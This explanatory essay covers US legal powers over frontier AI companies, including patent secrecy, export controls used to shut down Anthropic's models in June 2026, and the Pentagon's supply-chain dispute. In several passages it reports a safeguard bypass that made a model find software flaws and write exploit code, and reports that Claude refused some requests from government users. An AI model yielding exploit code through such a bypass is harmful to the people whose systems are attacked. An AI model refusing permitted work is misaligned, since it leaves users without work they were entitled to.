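*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how patent office staff compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects and send any that match to a defense or other agency. The current list is classified, but a 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. If the agency's head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, as the patent office explained in the Federal Register (2025).

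A secrecy order prevents the inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, from disclosing it. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime an order lapses after a year unless the government renews it, which it can do indefinitely. Inventors can ask the agency to lift the order, appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. But a House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Inventors may not know why the government chose their application.

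The patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a later count of 6,543 in force. Very few orders affect people like Larkfield's researchers. Most cover work by government laboratories and contractors, which the Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2016* calls "the government silencing itself". The office imposed 49 new orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, in fiscal 2016, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The NSA sponsored only two new orders of any kind in the five years to 2024.

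An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Many training methods are easier to protect as trade secrets, because a patent application has to explain the invention well enough for a competent outsider to reproduce it. A company that does want a patent can often publish first, since American law gives inventors up to a year after their own disclosure to apply. A secrecy order has little effect once foreign researchers have read about the method. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened this gap in the Act, especially for disclosures made abroad.

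### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act applies even without a patent application. Since 1946 it has defined a category of "Restricted Data", which today covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the government has declassified it. The definition makes no exception for a bomb design that a private citizen works out independently.

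The government has applied this law to a private company's research. Around 1970, KMS Industries, a Michigan company, wanted to develop nuclear fusion with lasers at its own expense. The Atomic Energy Commission considered parts of the work secret because the physics overlapped with that of hydrogen bombs. The company eventually signed a contract that let it continue the self-funded work under the commission's secrecy rules.

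If a Larkfield model produced a workable design for part of a nuclear weapon, the same law would cover the design. It wouldn't cover a better way to train models, however dangerous, because that isn't information about nuclear weapons or materials. The nuclear definition is too specific for officials to stretch it to include AI, as they could with a vague term like "national defense", so making AI research secret from birth would take a new statute.

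Congress would find it hard to write a law making private AI research secret. When it restricted atomic research in 1946, the government already employed nearly everyone in the country who knew how to build an atomic bomb, and the secret parts of the work had few civilian uses. Methods for training frontier models, however, also improve translation software and drug discovery, and researchers in many countries are looking for them. The law would soon be out of date if it defined the secret methods narrowly, but a broad definition would require thousands of graduate students to keep their work secret.

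### Secrecy by contract

The government can impose secrecy much more easily on a company that has agreed to it. Before doing classified work, a company signs a security agreement with the government. It has to keep the work in approved buildings and computer systems, obtain clearances for the staff involved, report security problems and let inspectors in. If foreigners own or influence the company, it may have to isolate the classified work from them. The contract comes with guidance on what is secret.

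These obligations cover the classified work and don't automatically extend to everything else the company does. Larkfield could run a secret project for the NSA in one building and publish papers from another. But a researcher who learns a classified technique on the NSA project can't use it in a public paper, even if Larkfield paid for all the work on the paper. Because the guidance may itself be classified, Larkfield's uncleared managers might not be told why a paper has to be withheld.

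The government also has a stronger case against people who have promised secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the agreement and made him give up his earnings from the book, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information.

Contracts therefore seem the most likely way for secrecy to spread through frontier AI. The government needs no new law, the company gets paid, and with each project more researchers need permission to publish. "Classified development" on the ladder of control would usually begin this way.

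### Free-speech limits

A law that stops publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts are very reluctant to allow. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers, although the government had written and classified the documents itself.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government did better at first. Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing his article. Unlike in 1971, it could cite a statute that expressly allowed injunctions, the Atomic Energy Act. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted one in March. He reasoned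 that mistakenly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than mistakenly limiting free speech.

After a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case that September and the magazine published the article. The appeals court never ruled, so the only decision in favor of the born-secret rule from the case is one trial judge's preliminary one. That decision is even weaker support for suppressing a paper on AI training methods, because the government would lack the specific statute it had in this case and could not point to a weapon whose effects nobody disputed.

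*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written and wanted to publish along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in his favor. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be a way for scientists to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion with too little review by judges.

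That victory was also incomplete, because the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. In 2000, however, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. For an AI lab, a paper describing a training method is the easiest case to defend, because it is ordinary scientific writing. Code would be harder to defend, and model weights would be the hardest, because the panel in *Bernstein* relied on programmers reading source code to learn from each other, and people don't read the billions of numbers in a model that way.

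Nestor thinks patent secrecy orders may also be unconstitutional prior restraints. Few inventors have made that argument in court, partly because it is hard to argue in public about an invention they are not allowed to describe.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began making important discoveries in cryptography, a field it had dominated. It first tried using existing laws, and in 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, put a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and his university protested, and the government lifted the order within months.

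Funding research was another possible way to make it secret. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA encryption, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his next project. Adleman objected because work produced for the NSA could be classified. The foundation eventually funded the project itself.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted to review cryptography papers before publication. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer. NSA officials raised the idea of a law requiring review, but in 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system, in which researchers could send papers to the NSA and refuse any changes it asked for. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even this. Some researchers took part and others ignored the system. Congress never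 made review compulsory, and public research on cryptography kept growing.

Companies had more reason than professors to cooperate. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

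### The pause in AI cryptography

By late 2026, the NSA was seeking a similar say over AI companies. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose, and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention any legal order.

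Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that both companies and Google had paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) also reports the request but says it was unclear whether every lab had complied. One worry among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

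The NSA is now considering whether to require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and to require that the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. None of the laws above clearly allows the NSA to impose such rules on research that a company pays for itself, but the agency could write them into contracts, or companies could accept them voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make these decisions about encryption.

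If the reports are accurate, a security agency has stopped a line of research at leading labs without owning them or, as far as is known, issuing an order, which comes close to a takeover in this one field. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But officials may only want to give banks and browsers a few months to replace weak encryption, and a pause could achieve that even if it couldn't keep the mathematics secret for long.

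### Could the government stop Larkfield's paper?

Suppose Larkfield's researchers plan to post a paper on Monday describing their cheaper training method. Whether the government can legally keep it secret depends on how they did the work.

| What Larkfield has done | Law that could stop the paper | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Used only its own money and ideas | No secrecy law | Never, unless Congress passes a new one |
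| Applied for a patent | Invention Secrecy Act | Once the patent office issues an order |
| Used classified information from a government contract | The contract and the classification rules | As soon as researchers use the information |
| Sold the method to the government | Executive Order 13526 and the terms of sale | Once the government owns and classifies it |
| Included a secret nuclear-weapon design as an example | Atomic Energy Act | From the moment the design exists |

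Even a patent application might not delay the paper. Larkfield could apply on Friday and publish on Monday, before the patent office had sent the application to the Pentagon. Google similarly filed for a patent on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in May 2017 and published the paper in June. Export controls, which limit foreigners' access to technology, generally exempt published research.

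If officials learned of the paper over the weekend, the Justice Department could ask a judge for an emergency injunction. It would have to explain how publication would cause grave and almost immediate harm, even though a rival would still need to train a model with the method and then misuse it. A judge might grant a few days' delay to consider the arguments. In 1971, the courts delayed publication of the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks before the newspapers won.

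A phone call from the NSA asking Larkfield to withdraw the paper might work better. Larkfield could legally refuse, but if it also wanted a Pentagon contract, its executives might well comply, as Xerox did.

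## Export controls and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Secrecy law gives officials little power over a model that a company built with its own money, but export law covers privately owned technology and lets the Commerce Department act within hours. On June 12, 2026, the department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and by that night the company had shut the models off for every customer.

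### How export law applies inside the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. Most American products need no export license, but some, such as the best AI chips, need one for certain countries.

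BIS usually adds a product to its export controls by publishing a rule. It can move faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a license for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a broader rule.

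Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States has exported it to that person's home country, even if it never crosses a border. Suppose Larkfield employs a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, and its model weights need a license for export to Canada. Larkfield would need that license to give her a copy of the weights, unless she were a permanent resident of the United States.

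Model weights fit this rule fairly well, because whoever receives them has the technology. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that control that May. Customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a model running on the company's servers and get back answers. The main legal question about the June order is whether that exchange is an export.

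### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, but has stronger safeguards that pass many questions about hacking to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organizations that defend important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

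*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off one such company when the government asked.

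*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. This claim rests on one unnamed person, but it makes the theory of a secret intelligence motive somewhat more plausible than it appears in the Cairo Review essay.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials, on a call about something else, that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy called him the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a reason not to want a shutdown. Axios reports that at least five other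 companies contacted officials that night or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they didn't explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. The requirement had no end date, and violating it could bring criminal penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

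### Why a rule about foreigners worked as a recall

A company shipping chips can check the buyer and the delivery address, but Fable 5's users signed up online with an email address. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that the registration form didn't ask for nationality and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software. Even knowing a user's location wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic would have made an unlicensed export if Fable 5 had helped a French student at an American university with an essay.

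Business customers made compliance harder still, because many had built Anthropic's models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such tools could automatically pass on a foreign employee's requests. Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control covering staff could also bar some of the researchers who were supposed to fix the problem. Defense One (2026) reported that the order could disrupt some of the NSA's own work with the models.

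Anthropic had a few hours' notice. With a few weeks, it might have checked passports, as banks do, and kept the models running for Americans. Export law gives Commerce no general power to recall a product from American customers, but a rule this broad, imposed this quickly, had the same effect and achieved what officials had been asking for since that morning.

### The dispute over the bypass

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, called this the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fortune (2026) reports his account, in which Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model and the administration issued the order reluctantly.

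Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued that probably no developer can make safeguards that nobody can get around, and that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the labs could hardly release anything new.

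Several security experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities", according to TechSpot. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls...*.

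Anthropic has the stronger case about what the bypass produced, because it named the models it had compared, while officials gave it only verbal evidence. But officials could accept the comparison and still worry. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so a bypass with harmless results might have meant that a more harmful one was possible. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models didn't need the same treatment because they fell short of Mythos's level. By that reasoning, the danger was what someone might get out of Fable 5 next. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a bypass that would unlock its hacking abilities broadly, and by June 30 nobody had found one.

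### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington that Sunday, but the first talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown then met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei kept a low profile, which reduced the friction.

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than the other model, presumably because officials could approve its users one by one. Commerce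 lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with Anthropic still discussing wider access with the government |

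The US lifted the controls conditionally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

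Anthropic also publicly committed to let the government test new models that advance abilities that matter to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It promised to lend staff to the testers and give the government computing power for research.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new filter was a small gain for such a disruptive order. The promises about future models mattered more to the government because they apply to systems Anthropic hadn't yet built.

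### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, and his department held the legal authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence, and CAISI was only peripherally involved.

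The Pentagon had no formal vote on the order, because BIS can send an "is informed" letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. He also denied that a phone call had prompted it, saying the Commerce Department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

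The NSA may have had more influence than the procedure suggests. It had reportedly lobbied for controls. Defense One also quotes Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that the NSA's director had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Outsiders can't check this second-hand account of a secret matter. If it is roughly right, it would explain why the agency wanted controls before anyone at Amazon had tested Fable 5.

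The order reached the third rung of the ladder, release control, while Anthropic's investors kept all their shares. But the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, issued it on security grounds, under pressure from the White House and the Treasury. Calling the order a takeover by security agencies would require evidence that the NSA made the decision and Commerce carried it out, not just that the NSA lobbied for it.

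The order also affected other companies. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, and Altman complained that the process wasn't optimal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June 2 executive order. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Even if the government never carried it out, the threat of another overnight shutdown would be persuasive to a company like Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion.

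### The doubtful legal basis

Commerce cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS rule for items that might reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the concern about military-intelligence services had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. But Commerce had never before used that rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world, including Canadians and Britons.

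It is even less clear that using a model counts as exporting it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who uses software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code, has not received an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce could already control it.

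Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model can leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a problem with this reply in the rules on ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 a deemed export either.

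Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and considers the government's authority at least plausible. He suggests that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. That would be a reason to control those answers, but a weaker reason to stop foreign users from making harmless requests, such as proofreading a letter, unless the safeguards were too poor to tell the two kinds of request apart. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that poor.

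Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and a week later Commerce lifted the controls. The order had its effect in less than three weeks, much less time than the courts took in the steel case.

### Emergency powers over transactions

A president who found export law too narrow could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The government can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

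In one respect, IEEPA suits AI models better than export law does. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so officials wouldn't have to argue that a service is really an export. But Congress has barred the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", a category meant for works such as books and films. Anthropic could argue that a model's answers belong in that category, and Legion LegalTech has already made a similar argument against the Commerce order.

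IEEPA also requires a foreign connection. Officials could use it to block Larkfield's deal with a Saudi investor, but it would be poorly suited to making Larkfield train a model for the Pentagon.

### Why a frontier company probably couldn't leave

A company that objected to such orders might threaten to move abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block the move with export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), without asking Congress. To escape US control, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it.

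The chips would be the hardest to move. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and a frontier company would need to move millions, while smugglers usually manage a few thousand at a time. Buying new ones abroad wouldn't solve the problem, because chipmakers depend on American equipment and software, and Washington could threaten to cut off any chipmaker that supplied the company.

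The company would also have to pay foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, and under IEEPA the president could block those payments along with the transfer of the weights. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would refuse to help. The company couldn't leave secretly either, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Redwood Research compares the likely reaction to the one Lockheed Martin would face if it announced a move to Canada. Redwood doesn't expect the recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs to protect a departing company, because tariffs are taxes and an order blocking the move would ban transactions outright.

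The argument is convincing for a sudden departure, but less so for individuals, who could probably still leave one at a time with their own savings. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus that the June order would push many Chinese-born researchers to go home. Redwood Research replies that the researchers' knowledge wouldn't be enough to compete with companies that still have the chips and the code. A gradual departure would also be harder to stop. A lab could open an office in London one year and rent a data center in the Gulf the next, and no single step would look like leaving. Redwood Research expects a backlash even then, but officials would have to notice the pattern early.

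If the argument is right, companies can no longer fend off regulation by threatening to leave, as they have before. This favors the forecasts of gradual control, because stopping a company from leaving is legally much easier than nationalizing it, and a president could do it years earlier. Officials still couldn't choose what the company builds, but a company that objected to the government's terms would have to bargain or go to court, as Anthropic had already found in its dealings with the Pentagon.

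## Military contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon can also gain some control over frontier AI as a customer. AI companies sell their models under usage policies that prohibit certain uses. A company that wants the Pentagon's business may agree to drop some of those limits, and military officials then decide how to use the model. By January 2026, Anthropic was letting the Pentagon use its Claude models for offensive hacking, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

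Selling a model for use on classified networks also means handing a copy to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, which then tests and runs it. After that, Anthropic can't change the model, switch it off or see what military users ask. It can influence how the model is used only through the contract and any refusals it trained into the model beforehand.

The Pentagon's direct payments are small for a company of Anthropic's size, with a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. But many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military, and they may drop Claude if the Pentagon objects to it. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The threat of a ban therefore gives the Pentagon much more power over the company than its payments do.

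### The two limits Anthropic kept

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Officials asked the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

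On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In his AI strategy, he promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either of the forbidden uses. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little. The two sides disagreed about whether existing law was enough protection, and about who should decide. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers never considered. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people and use a model to read through them, which its staff could never do. He objected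 to autonomous weapons for a more practical reason, since he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough.

Officials objected to having to ask a supplier for permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Still, a commander might reasonably not want a supplier raising such questions during an operation.

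### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars it from some government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

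Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

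Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Amazon, for example, hosts Anthropic's models and sells cloud services to the military. If Amazon had obeyed the ban, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had cut off Claude. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

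### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign spies might tamper with the Pentagon's technology. The heads of civilian agencies could also use the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

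| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
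| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Soon enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The two limits had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start, and while they applied, officials had granted the company a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

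The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract terms. Lin pointed out that, by this argument, accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have protected the company, so the refusal alone couldn't explain the designation.

The technical case against Anthropic also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first told the court that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government came to rely on the risk of hidden faults in future models. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss such faults. It also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other company's. The concern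 has some basis, because tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every supplier, so it is a better argument for the government training its own models than for excluding one company.

Lin also held that the 2010 statute covers secret attacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. It never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the undersecretary responsible for intelligence. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

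The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April they declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

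In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the exclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, described in the California ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also thought the dispute about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

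Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean skillfully controlling something, whatever the motive, so the statute could cover restrictions that Anthropic imposed openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

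Henderson's reading fits the rest of the statute's list better, since sabotage and malicious functions are plainly attacks. The majority's practical concern is harder to dismiss, because a model that refuses an order in combat does the same harm whatever its makers intended. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by testing Claude and buying something else if Claude failed. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point at the hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

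The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict between the two rulings. Before the appeals court ruled, the Pentagon told it that the two designations were distinct and that Lin's decision didn't help Anthropic there, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed over the First Amendment, which applies equally in both. Lin gave great weight to the public attacks by Trump and Hegseth, while the Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

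They also disagreed about notice. The 2018 law normally requires the government to hear from a supplier before excluding it, but allows the government to do so later when national security is urgent. The majority was satisfied that Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterward. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the determination behind the exclusion on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth made it.

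### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

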